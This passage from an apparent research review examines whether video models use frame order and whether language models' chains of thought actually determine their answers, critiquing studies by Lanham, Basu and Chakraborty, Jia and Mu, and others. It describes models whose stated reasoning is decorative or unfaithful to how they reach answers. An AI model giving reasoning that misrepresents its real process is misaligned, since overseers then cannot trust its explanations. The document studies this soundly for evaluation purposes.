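*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves much less room for shortcuts. Each of its 600 items has two short videos with the same objects and background but different events, such as opening and closing. Each item also has two questions, and the correct answer to each question differs between the videos. On the strict paired measure, a model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos. Guessing would earn credit on 6.3% of items, while people earned it on 98.2%.

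The researchers tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, under four conditions:

| What GPT-5 received | Single answers correct | Whole items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in order | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| The same questions with shuffled frames | 49.6% | 3.0% |
| One randomly chosen frame | 52.2% | 4.5% |
| No video | 47.3% | 1.5% |

Shuffling cut the strict score from 46.3% to 3.0%, below the level of guessing. As with pair accuracy, a model gets no credit if it gives the same answer for both videos. In the published results for shuffled frames, 49.6% of GPT-5's single answers were right, but it answered a question correctly for both videos only 10.7% of the time. It therefore got exactly one of the two right in about 78% of cases (2 × 49.6 − 2 × 10.7). Because the correct answers are opposites, it gave the same answer twice in those cases, whereas a guessing model would do so half the time.

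The same calculation for ordered frames gives about 38%. So GPT-5 used frame order for nearly everything it got right on this test, but it still failed to distinguish the two videos on more than a third of the questions. It did worst on items about how an event unfolds, for instance gently or forcefully, solving 32.4% of them, compared with 58.3% of items about which event took place.

Sensitivity to order also varies within a single benchmark. Moment-Video consists of 1,000 questions about brief events, most of them lasting under a second. Its makers, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Video*, gave three open models the same frames in order and shuffled:

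| Question type (number of questions) | Qwen3.6-27B | InternVL3.5-30B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something happened or changed (135) | 28.9% → 29.6% | 17.8% → 18.5% | 32.6% → 34.1% |
| How many times it happened (472) | 21.4% → 11.0% | 14.2% → 10.8% | 17.2% → 8.1% |
| How it happened (308) | 34.7% → 26.3% | 23.7% → 22.1% | 31.2% → 28.6% |
| What followed from it (85) | 30.6% → 24.7% | 16.5% → 11.8% | 27.1% → 23.5% |

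Shuffling the frames reduced accuracy most on counting questions, where two of the models lost about half of theirs. This makes sense because counting a ball's bounces requires telling one bounce from the next, and shuffled frames only show the ball at various heights. Shuffling did not affect accuracy on questions about whether something happened, since the small gains in that row amount to one or two questions per model.

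Those steady scores could mean that the models ignored the video on such questions. To check, Liu and colleagues removed the frames showing the relevant events from 300 of the videos. On the 40 questions in this subset about whether something happened, Qwen's accuracy fell from 17.5% to 5%, InternVL's from 17.5% to 7.5% and Gemma's from 25% to 10%. The numbers are small, but all three models seem to have relied on seeing the event but not on the order of the frames, so shuffling is the wrong way to test a model's claim that "a bird flies past".

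### Reversing the frames or their position codes

A video model can get the order of the frames from two sources. The first is position codes, numbers that mark where each frame belongs in time. The second is causal attention, a restriction in most current language models that lets each part of the input draw only on the parts before it, so the order matters even without the codes.

In *Causality Matters*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) tested frame order and position codes separately in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using questions from TempCompass. In one condition, the frames entered the model in their normal order but with their position codes reversed. In the other, the frames entered last to first, but each kept its original code. Reversing a video in the ordinary way makes both changes, because the frames enter in the opposite order and receive new codes counting up from the start.

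Reversing the codes lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the question format, while reversing the sequence lowered it by up to 15.5 points. An experimenter who changed only the codes would have wrongly concluded that order hardly matters to this model.

The 15.5 points do not directly measure how much the model relies on frame order. TempCompass mixes questions about direction and event order with questions about such things as speed, and reversing the video changes the correct answer to only some of them. A model that followed every reversed event would lose nearly all its probability on the questions whose answers change and almost none on the rest, so the average depends on the share of each in the benchmark.

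In a further experiment on how the model used the sequence, the researchers blocked the question's access to all but one frame. With the frames in normal order, access to the last frame alone usually lowered the score by less than 2 points, while access to the first alone lowered it by over 8 on multiple-choice questions. The last frame therefore seems to collect information from the earlier ones. If it collected only content, such as the presence of a door and a man, reversing the video should not change its role.

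Shi and colleagues checked this on yes-or-no questions whose correct answer flips when the video is reversed. Reversing the frames inverted the pattern. Access to only the last frame now lowered the probability of the tracked answer the most, and access to only the first frame raised it. The inversion remained when they also reversed the position codes. So the information the last frame collects depends on the order in which the earlier frames arrived.

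This model also condenses eight input frames into four by merging them in pairs. Reversal keeps each pair together, but shuffling can make the model merge frames from distant moments. Some of the damage from shuffling could therefore come from these unfamiliar blends.

### Single frames and blind conditions

Comparing results on ordered and shuffled frames measures how much a model relies on frame order, but it cannot show what else the model relies on. To investigate that, experimenters add a single-frame condition, in which the model receives one still frame, and a blind condition, in which it receives only the question.

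When shuffling the frames barely changes a model's score, the result is hard to interpret without also testing the model blind, with no video. Suppose a model gets 60% with ordered frames and 58% with shuffled ones. If it gets 57% blind, it barely uses the video. If it gets 25% blind, it uses what the frames show but not their order. The first case is realistic, since Feng and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered up to half the questions on VideoMME and NExT-QA without any video.

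On *TimeBlind*, GPT-5 did no better with all the frames in shuffled order than with one random frame. *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different pattern on another task. The models watched short first-person clips of everyday activities such as cooking, each of which stopped just before the outcome of an action became visible. They had to state what the person was trying to do, why, and what would come next. A language model scored their answers from 0 to 100 by comparing them with human annotations.

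The researchers used 640 clips and four conditions: 16 frames in order, the same frames shuffled, the last frame alone, and only the name of the scene, such as "kitchen". The scene-name condition is slightly easier than a fully blind one, because a model can guess what people usually do in that place. The table shows how much each score differed from the score with ordered frames.

| Model | Shuffled frames | Last frame only | Scene name only |
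|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo | +0.3 | +1.4 | −41.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.6 | +7.4 | −33.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | −2.4 | +2.7 | −34.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | −1.4 | +3.1 | −35.8 |

Only Molmo2-8B did significantly worse when the frames were shuffled. All the models except Doubao did significantly better with just the last frame than with the whole clip. All four did far worse with only the scene name, so they were clearly using the visual input.

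The last frame of these clips shows the scene just before the action is complete, perhaps with a hand already on the tap, so it is probably the most useful single frame for guessing what the person intends. A randomly chosen frame, as in *TimeBlind*, would usually reveal less. The result therefore shows that one well-chosen frame was enough for much of this task, and that the other 15 sometimes distracted the models. Distraction may also explain why adding 15 seconds of earlier video within the same 16-frame limit significantly lowered three models' scores, although this change also left fewer frames for the action itself.

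### Does a steady score mean that the model sees a bag of frames?

Ahn and colleagues took the steady benchmark scores as a sign that models may infer the answer from isolated frames and knowledge of typical events. The evidence does not support the stronger conclusion that the models they tested treat a video as a *bag of frames*, an unordered collection in which only the content of each frame counts.

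A model that treated every video this way could not tell one order from another, so shuffling would not change its accuracy on any benchmark, except by chance. Shuffling lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy only slightly on most benchmarks, but by about a sixth on TVBench. The same paper introduces VECTOR, a benchmark that provides a clearer test. Its videos join short clips of unrelated actions, such as swimming and eating spaghetti, and models must list the actions in order. Knowledge of typical events does not help, because swimming is no more likely to come before eating spaghetti than after it. A model that recognized all four actions in a video but guessed their order would be right only one time in 24, or about 4%.

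| | Four actions in the right order | Eight actions in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% | 59% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | 23% | 0.3% |

Feng and colleagues had found that shuffling left the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro almost unchanged, but both models could evidently use frame order when the task required it. Even LLaVA-OneVision did much better than 4% with four actions, so it could use order to some extent. With eight actions, it still identified about 80% of them but almost never got the whole sequence right.

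The steady scores of GPT-4o and Gemini were therefore mostly due to flaws in the benchmarks. But another experiment by Ahn and colleagues suggests that the models are flawed too. They took instructional videos with three to six events and asked three models to put written descriptions of the events in the order shown. Then they rearranged the events but kept the motion within each one running forward. In one video, someone arranges stones and pine needles, lights the needles and then looks at the ashes. When the researchers swapped the beginning and the end, so that the ashes came first, GPT-4o still gave the usual order.

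This was typical. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4o ordered 41% of the original videos correctly but only 2% of the rearranged ones. When it got a video right originally and wrong after the change, it repeated its original order 80% of the time, compared with 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 93% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nearly all the originally correct answers became wrong, so these percentages cover most of the videos the models had seemed to understand.

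The same model thus followed the order of unrelated clips but ignored the order of familiar procedures. Its expectations may have overridden what it saw, or instructional videos may be harder to follow, so that it relied on expectations because it could not make out the events. GPT-4o's 41% on the original videos is consistent with the second explanation, especially as some of those answers may have come from the descriptions alone. The researchers removed words such as "then" from the descriptions, but anyone can still guess that lighting a fire comes before looking at its ashes. A blind condition would show how often the models could order the events without the video.

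A model that relies on order can also still answer correctly after shuffling. Frames often contain signs of when they were taken, such as a half-eaten apple, and a model might use these to restore the sequence, much as language models can restore the order of shuffled words. The rearranged instructional videos are useful because a model that restores the usual sequence gets the wrong answer.

### Telling a bad question from a bad model

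An experimenter can attribute a model's errors to ignoring frame order only if people can answer the questions from the ordered video and the model can't answer them from the text or a single frame. *TimeBlind* meets these conditions. People solved 98.2% of its items, and GPT-5's accuracy on single answers was close to 50% both without the video and with only one frame. GPT-5's failures with ordered frames are therefore hard to attribute to flaws in the questions.

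The errors could still come partly from frame sampling. At one frame per second, a quick movement may fall between two frames. Raising the rate to five per second improved GPT-5's strict score from 46.3% to 51.0% and that of Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the study, from 48.2% to 56.2%. At ten per second, both scores dropped. For *Moment-Video*, Liu and colleagues had people inspect the sampled frames for 300 questions. At eight frames per second, the frames contained enough evidence to answer 278 to 291 of the questions, depending on the model, but the four open models answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly. Missing frames explain some of the errors at low sampling rates, but far from all of them.

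The results from *EgoIntent* are less conclusive. People scored 70.7 on a subset of its clips and the best model scored 53.8, so the models have room to improve. But the human score comes from ordinary clips. Testing people on the shuffled clips and single frames would show whether the task itself explains why the models don't benefit from frame order. If people did as well with the last frame alone, it would. If they did worse, the models would be missing information that people use.

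The same care applies when a model gives the order of events as its reason. Suppose it says that the man entered after the door opened because the door moves first in the clip. If it gives the same answer without the clip, the question is a poor test of that explanation, since the model could have answered without using the order of events. Suppose instead that it answers at chance both without the clip and from any single frame, and that people can easily see the change when the experimenter swaps the two events. If the model still answers "after" for the swapped clip, that is strong evidence that it did not follow the order it described.

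## Deleting and falsifying reasoning steps

The tests on words, image patches and video frames alter the model's input, but an experimenter can also leave the question unchanged and alter the chain of thought. If a model writes "5 + 3 = 8" and then answers "8", the experimenter can delete that line, or change it to "5 + 7 = 12", and see whether the answer changes. The result can depend heavily on whether the model is allowed to keep reasoning. In *forced-answer mode*, it must answer immediately after reading the altered text. In other tests it continues the reasoning first, so it can fix the altered reasoning or build on it.

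### The four original tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the tests that most later work adapts in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter language model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The chains averaged four sentences.

| Test | What the experimenters did | What the model then wrote | What they compared |
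|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the chain off after a given sentence | Only the answer | How often the answer stayed the same |
| Added mistake | Replaced one sentence with a false version and cut the rest | The rest of the chain, then the answer | How often the answer stayed the same |
| Paraphrase | Reworded the beginning of the chain | The rest of the chain, then the answer | Accuracy |
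| Filler tokens | Replaced the whole chain with rows of dots | Only the answer | Accuracy |

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model's original reasoning multiplied the two figures and correctly gave 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the second sentence of that reasoning, the model clearly used the falsified number. It calculated 6%, found that this wasn't an option, and picked 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% was slightly closer.

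To summarize the first two tests, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer matched the original against how much of the chain remained intact. The *area over the curve* is the area between that line and 100%. Suppose a chain has four sentences, and the model gives its original answer 40% of the time with no reasoning, 50% after one sentence, 60% after two, 90% after three and 100% after all four. With straight lines between the points, the area over the curve is 0.325. An area of zero would mean that the answer never changed, however little of the chain remained intact.

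| Task | Early answering | Added mistake | Accuracy without → with chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

On AQuA, the model's answer with the full chain differed from its answer without the chain more than 60% of the time. On ARC Easy and two similar science tasks, the answers differed less than 10% of the time. LogiQA answers depended on the chain far more than MMLU answers did but gained only one point of accuracy, so a model can rely on a chain without benefiting much from it. On every task, measured reliance was higher with added mistakes than with early answering. Random sampling may explain part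 of that difference, because a newly generated continuation can end in a different answer even without a mistake.

The other two tests checked whether a chain helped only through a code hidden in its exact wording, or only by giving the model more tokens over which to compute. Paraphrasing the chain would remove the benefit of a hidden code, but accuracy hardly changed. If extra tokens were enough, replacing the chain with filler dots would also help, but it did not. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version of the filler test that later researchers have used, which replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. This version measures reliance on the chain as a whole and no longer tests whether extra computation helps.

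Lanham and colleagues also found an early form of the now-disputed difficulty effect. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems with between 2 and 16 numbers, the reasoning mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. They suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might have to choose a less capable model.

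### Removing one step at a time

Reasoning models now write hundreds of steps for a hard problem, so a result for the whole chain says little about any particular line. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, therefore tested single sentences. They removed one sentence from a finished chain, showed the model the rest and asked for the answer. *Step necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also showed each sentence without the others. *Step sufficiency* is the share of sentences that lead to the original answer in this condition. (A third test shuffled the sentences.)

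| Model | Film reviews: necessity / sufficiency | School mathematics | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% / 98% | 9% / 80% | 0.1% / 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% / 91% | 5% / 89% | 2% / 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11% / 97% | 4% / 93% | 4% / 79% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37% / 61% | 28% / 71% | not reported |
| Small open models (average) | 8% / 76% | 55% / 14% | not reported |

In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. Claude Opus 4.6 solved it in two steps, finding that 9 eggs remained and then that they sold for $18. It still answered $18 when the experimenters removed either step. When they removed the subtraction from the reasoning of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, it answered $32, the price of all 16 eggs.

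Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning *decorative* when necessity is low and sufficiency high, and conclude that most leading models produce mainly decorative reasoning. The test alone does not support that conclusion, because each prompt also repeated the original question. A model judging a film review, for example, saw the review again next to the single sentence of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified reviews about as well with no reasoning, so nearly any sentence would have seemed sufficient. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) treats the same observation as a warning about the method. It tests each step alone to find "shortcut" steps, which can invalidate sufficiency scores for any chain that contains them.

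Basu and Chakraborty anticipate the objection that the chains may contain several routes to the answer. They argue that if a model has *k* routes that each suffice, removing a step can disrupt at most one in *k*, so necessity can be no higher than 1/*k*. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews would then imply about 1,000 routes, an absurd number. But 1/*k* is only a maximum, so low necessity doesn't require many routes. Two complete and separate routes are enough to make necessity zero, because removing any one sentence leaves the other route intact. The review in the prompt and the remaining sentences already provide two such routes.

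An earlier version of the paper covered 10 models and four tasks, and its main exceptions to the decorative pattern were MiniMax-M2.5 on film reviews and Kimi-K2.5 on sorting news by topic. The April 2026 version covers 16 models and six tasks. It adds models trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers. Some of these have very high step necessity, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, which reaches 88% on both film reviews and mathematics. Basu and Chakraborty now name this kind of training as the strongest predictor of whether a model uses its steps.

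The film-review figure for o4-mini is hard to believe. The paper combines the two measures into one score, necessity × (1 − sufficiency), and reports 0.87 for this case. Since necessity is 88%, sufficiency must be about 1%. But the task has only two labels, so a model guessing at random would match its original answer half the time. The most likely explanation is that most of the responses contained no readable answer and the program counted them as changed.

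Errors of this kind occurred during the study. On the news task, the program that extracted answers at first mistook passing mentions of a topic for the model's choice, which gave Claude 27% accuracy and 73% step necessity. After a correction, the figures were 86% and 3.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's published results on the same task, 36% accuracy and 76% necessity, look much like Claude's before the correction. When accuracy is near chance or nobody has checked the raw answers, high step necessity is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on its stated steps.

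### Changing the numbers in a step

Removing a step from an intact chain cannot reveal its influence if another step repeats the same information. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them damaged. They damage a step by adding small random amounts to its numbers, so the text still reads normally. They make the model answer immediately after the tested step and record the probability *P* that it assigns to its original final answer.

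Two differences make up the score:

- *N* = *P*(intact context, intact step) − *P*(intact context, altered step)
- *S* = *P*(altered context, intact step) − *P*(altered context, altered step)

The *True-Thinking Score* of a reasoning step is (|*N*| + |*S*|)/2, where *N* and *S* are the changes in the answer's probability when the step is altered, with the earlier steps intact for *N* and altered for *S*. Suppose a chain works out that 9 × 2 = 18 and then checks the result. With the earlier steps intact, altering the check might lower the probability of "18" only from 0.95 to 0.94, so *N* is 0.01. With the earlier steps altered, altering the check might lower it from 0.70 to 0.20, so *S* is 0.50. The check scores 0.255, although it would have seemed almost useless if tested only with the earlier steps intact.

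Most steps score very low. On competition problems from AIME, the average score for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. By that standard, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on the MATH benchmark were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Some of these steps were self-checks. In some cases, the experimenters altered the earlier reasoning but left the self-check intact, and the model answered wrongly even though the check gave the right result.

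Because the model is forced to answer at each step, a low score does not necessarily mean that the step is unimportant. An early step may set up an equation that everything later depends on, but if the model cannot yet solve the problem at that point, the probability of the final answer is low whether the equation is right or wrong. This may be one reason later steps tended to score higher. The method also suits calculations better than plans, since a plan such as "try substitution instead" contains no number to change.

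The scores do predict which steps a model can do without. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps and had it answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. They then trained a smaller Nemotron model on chains shortened in this way. Its reasoning on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens, a cut of a third, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. (The paper gives the reduction as 66%, which is the share that remained.)

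A further experiment suggests that models can read the steps they ignore. Zhao and colleagues derived a direction from the difference in internal activity between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added it to a model's activations while it processed a falsified step it had ignored. On one set of competition problems, this made a Qwen-based model follow the false step and lose its correct answer in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random direction of the same size.

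### Bypass, self-correction and propagation

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, let the model continue after a falsified step. Suppose a problem says that someone with five apples buys three more. The model's step gives the total as 5 + 3 = 8. The experimenters change it to say that she buys seven, for a total of 12, delete everything after it and have the model carry on. Three things can happen:

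- In a *bypass*, the model writes that she has 8 apples, as if the false step were not there.
- In a *self-correction*, it points out that the problem says three, not seven, and recovers.
- In a *propagation*, it continues with 12 apples and gets the answer wrong.

Jia and Mu used only questions the model had first answered correctly. The table gives accuracy on the original questions, followed by the share of falsified steps that propagated.

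| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% / 3.9% | 55.3% / 12.4% | 38.5% / 5.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% / 22.3% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 52.4% / 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning puzzles) | 57.9% / 40.9% | 40.1% / 65.5% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, propagation rose as accuracy fell. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the variation within MMLU is better evidence of this pattern. All MMLU questions have four options, and the experimenters falsified steps in the same five ways. Gemma's propagation rate still ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where the model was very accurate, to 53.7% on questions about global facts.

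The experimenters also separated the effect of task difficulty from that of the kind of falsehood. They had originally changed numbers or operators on GSM8K and inserted false claims, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer, on the other benchmarks. For this comparison, they tried both kinds of falsehood on GSM8K and on the multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard.

| Falsified part (Gemma-2-9B) | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
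|---|---|---|
| A number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| A claim in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of falsehood propagated more on the harder task. Adding 1 to a number did about as much damage as doubling it. Jia and Mu fitted a statistical model to all their data and attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of falsehood. The table shows a larger effect of type. On multistep arithmetic, changed numbers propagated 46 percentage points more often than false claims, which propagated less often there than on the much easier MMLU. Difficulty seems to matter most when the falsehood affects the calculation the model is actually carrying out.

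The distinction between bypass and self-correction is much less reliable. A language model sorted the continuations, and when the researchers reworded its instructions, the share of bypasses among continuations with correct answers ranged from 4% to 89%. Propagation does not depend on those instructions, because a continuation counts as propagation only if its final answer is wrong. The measured propagation rate was still too high for BIG-Bench Hard, because the scoring program rejected some correct answers. When two people checked a random sample, the rate was 24% instead of 44%. That was still higher than the 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the order of the three benchmarks did not change.

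### Are most steps decorative?

The claims that most steps are decorative and that answers depend on the steps in hard tasks conflict less than they appear to. Both studies tested school mathematics, their only shared task, and found that damage to a single step rarely matters for a model that is good at it. Basu and Chakraborty's other tasks are also easy for leading models. GPT-5.4 got at least 94% right on film reviews, mathematics and medical questions. Its low step necessity on these tasks doesn't show whether the steps would matter on problems it can barely solve.

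Several results suggest that models rely more on their written reasoning when problems are harder. These include the MMLU comparison, the old addition experiment, and a study by Du and colleagues, who had models continue repeatedly from every point in their own chains of thought. They call a step *consequential* if it shifts the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Responses to AIME problems almost always contained at least one such step, while many responses to easier problems contained none.

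Even so, only 1.8% of the steps were consequential for the smallest model they tested, across a mix of easy and hard problems. A chain can therefore matter a great deal even when most of its sentences do not, so counting consequential sentences is a poor way to measure how much the chain matters. Basu and Chakraborty use the term *scaffolding* for cases where a model needs its chain to do well but can spare any one step. Their main example is Kimi-K2.5 on school mathematics, where removing a step changed the answer only about 1% of the time but reasoning raised accuracy by 94 points. That gain implies that the model solves about 2% of these problems without reasoning, which is suspiciously low for such a large model, so the example needs checking.

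Falsifying a step tends to do more damage than removing one, because a model can use the question to fill a gap, but a false number contradicts the question. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini applied false arithmetic, reversed logic, swapped facts and deletions to the reasoning chains of eleven leading models. In about a fifth of trials, the answer did not change even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on request, so this failure is common but far from typical.

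How the experimenters obtain the new answer also matters. Jia and Mu argue that asking the model separately for its final answer, as Basu and Chakraborty did, lets it solve the problem again from the question. Jia and Mu instead have the model continue its reasoning, which reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the model can still start over.

The evidence for the difficulty effect comes mostly from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the DeepSeek model does not fit the pattern well. That model was less accurate than Gemma on all three benchmarks but followed false steps less often on two of them, perhaps because it was trained to check its work. Guessing may also inflate the effect, since more of the initially correct answers on a hard task are guesses, and a guess can change after any disturbance. Jia and Mu did find that continuations with wrong answers reused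 more of the inserted wording, which suggests that many of them followed the false step. A harmless rewording at the same point would show how many answers change even without a false step.

This evidence suggests that leading models don't need most individual sentences of their reasoning on tasks that are easy for them, and that smaller models depend more on their written reasoning as tasks get harder for them. Few studies have tested whether the largest models also depend more on it at the limit of their ability.

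### Which steps look important to readers

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, compared readers' views of which lines matter in a chain of thought with the results of removing steps. They took chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for school mathematics problems and picked a target sentence in each. They then removed one earlier sentence at a time, kept the others and had the model write the target sentence again. If the target sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the removed sentence.

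Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. They saw the reasoning chain up to the target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences it depended on, with the start of the rewritten sentence as a hint. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. They scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's chains and 21% on Qwen's. Pooling their judgments helped only a little. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right 40% of the time.

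One question helps explain the low scores. The problem is about a man who runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint. Removing it made no difference, presumably because the problem also states the length. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that line, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

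Removing the line changed what the model wrote next, but may not have changed how it calculated the distance. The participants were probably looking for the source of a fact, while the test measured what prompted the model to write a sentence. The experiment therefore shows that readers are poor at predicting how a model's text will develop, but not that they would be equally poor at finding the steps that the final answer depends on.

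Du and colleagues studied the second question, using language models as the readers. On chains that ended in a wrong answer, judges trained for the task did much better than the untrained ones described earlier. Of the 0.5% of steps that the better judges rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential, close to the attainable maximum of about 61%. On chains that ended in a correct answer, only 8% to 16% of the top-rated steps were consequential, against a maximum of about 72%. Chains with wrong answers may be easier to judge because models often invent the wrong answer in the last step, where a judge can spot it without following the reasoning.

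Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of importance. Suppose a model has to evaluate a long logical expression and writes out the value of one part. If it would almost always have written that value correctly, adding the step hardly changes the probability of the final answer, so Du and colleagues count the step as unimportant. But if the model had written the wrong value, its answer might well have been wrong too. A reader who marks the step as important has understood the logic of the solution but is scored as wrong.

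## Changing the order of reasoning steps

Shuffling a chain of thought keeps all of its steps and changes only their order. Suppose a model adds four prices and writes "12 + 7 = 19", "19 + 30 = 49", "49 + 5 = 54" and "The total is 54". Order could matter when a model reads the finished chain, when it writes the chain, or when it learns from such chains in training. When reading, it can find the total wherever that sentence appears. When writing, it can hardly produce "49 + 5" before it has worked out the 49. A model trained on such chains will tend to write its own steps in the order it saw. Most shuffling experiments test only reading, and their results do not apply to writing or learning.

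### Reading a finished chain

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* had three open models write chains of thought, then shuffled each chain and returned it to the model that wrote it, in forced-answer mode. Each model wrote ten chains for each problem in AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers. CodeElo problems require working programs. The table shows accuracy in percent.

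| Unit shuffled | AIME: OLMo-3.1-32B | AIME: GPT-OSS-120B | AIME: DeepSeek-V3.1 | Code: OLMo-3.1-32B | Code: GPT-OSS-120B | Code: DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.00 | 91.33 | 88.67 | 55.91 | 50.25 | 63.48 |
| Lines | 78.00 | 90.94 | 89.67 | 46.31 | 43.38 | 61.03 |
| Words within each line | 72.00 | 90.60 | 90.33 | 3.94 | 36.03 | 65.69 |
| All words | 77.67 | 62.21 | 89.67 | 0.25 | 31.06 | 27.21 |
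| All subwords | 1.33 | 3.33 | 16.33 | 12.81 | 27.45 | 20.83 |
| (No chain of thought) | 0.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 7.64 | 21.81 | 0.00 |

Shuffling the lines of the reasoning chains left accuracy on AIME almost unchanged. This may be partly because each line still made sense alone. Chains also often state their answer several times, but even with every occurrence of the answer masked, shuffling the lines lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by only 2 points. On graduate-level science questions, shuffling the lines lowered OLMo's accuracy by 2.5 points and did not lower that of the other two models.

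On AIME, shuffling all the words did little more damage to OLMo and DeepSeek, whereas shuffling subwords nearly destroyed the accuracy of OLMo and GPT-OSS. The paper concludes that whole words are the smallest units a model needs. But in mathematics, a "word" can be a whole calculation. One of the published chains contains "21+7=28", which counts as a single word if the program split the text at spaces. Word shuffling would then have left many small calculations intact, while subword shuffling would have broken them up.

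Code was the exception. Shuffling all the words lowered OLMo's accuracy from 55.91% to 0.25%, which is worse than its score with no chain. An AIME answer is a single number that most kinds of shuffling leave intact, but a program is long and works only in the right order, so a model that copies fragments from a scrambled draft will probably produce code that doesn't run. Even line shuffling lowered accuracy on code by 9.6 points for OLMo and 6.9 for GPT-OSS, so the paper is wrong to say that line shuffling lowers accuracy by less than half a point in all three domains.

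This tolerance does not come from training in step-by-step reasoning. A version of OLMo without instruction tuning scored 78.33% on AIME with the chains intact, 78.67% with their lines shuffled and 78.33% with all their words shuffled.

### How much local order a reader needs

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, restored word order a little at a time. One model wrote a chain of thought, and then the same or another model received the question with that chain and gave the final answer. Every condition used the same chains, so differences in the writing could not affect the comparison. The study covered eight pairings of models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. One pairing gave these results on 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam:

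| Chain that the answering model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% |
| Two-word blocks shuffled | 75.9% |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 78.3% |
| Five-word blocks shuffled | 81.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% |
| Original chain | 84.2% |

Shuffling the sentences cost less than a point. Shuffling all the words cost more, but the jumbled words still raised accuracy by almost 20 points over no chain. To express how much a block of *n* words adds, Wang and Wei define *gap recovery*:

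GR(*n*) = (accuracy with *n*-word blocks − accuracy with all words shuffled) / (accuracy with sentences shuffled − accuracy with all words shuffled)

A gap recovery of 0 means the blocks help no more than single words, and 1 means they help as much as whole sentences. For three-word blocks, gap recovery is (78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6) = 8.7 / 13.9, or about 0.63. For two-word blocks, it is 0.45. Three-word blocks are therefore the shortest that recover at least half of the gap for this pairing.

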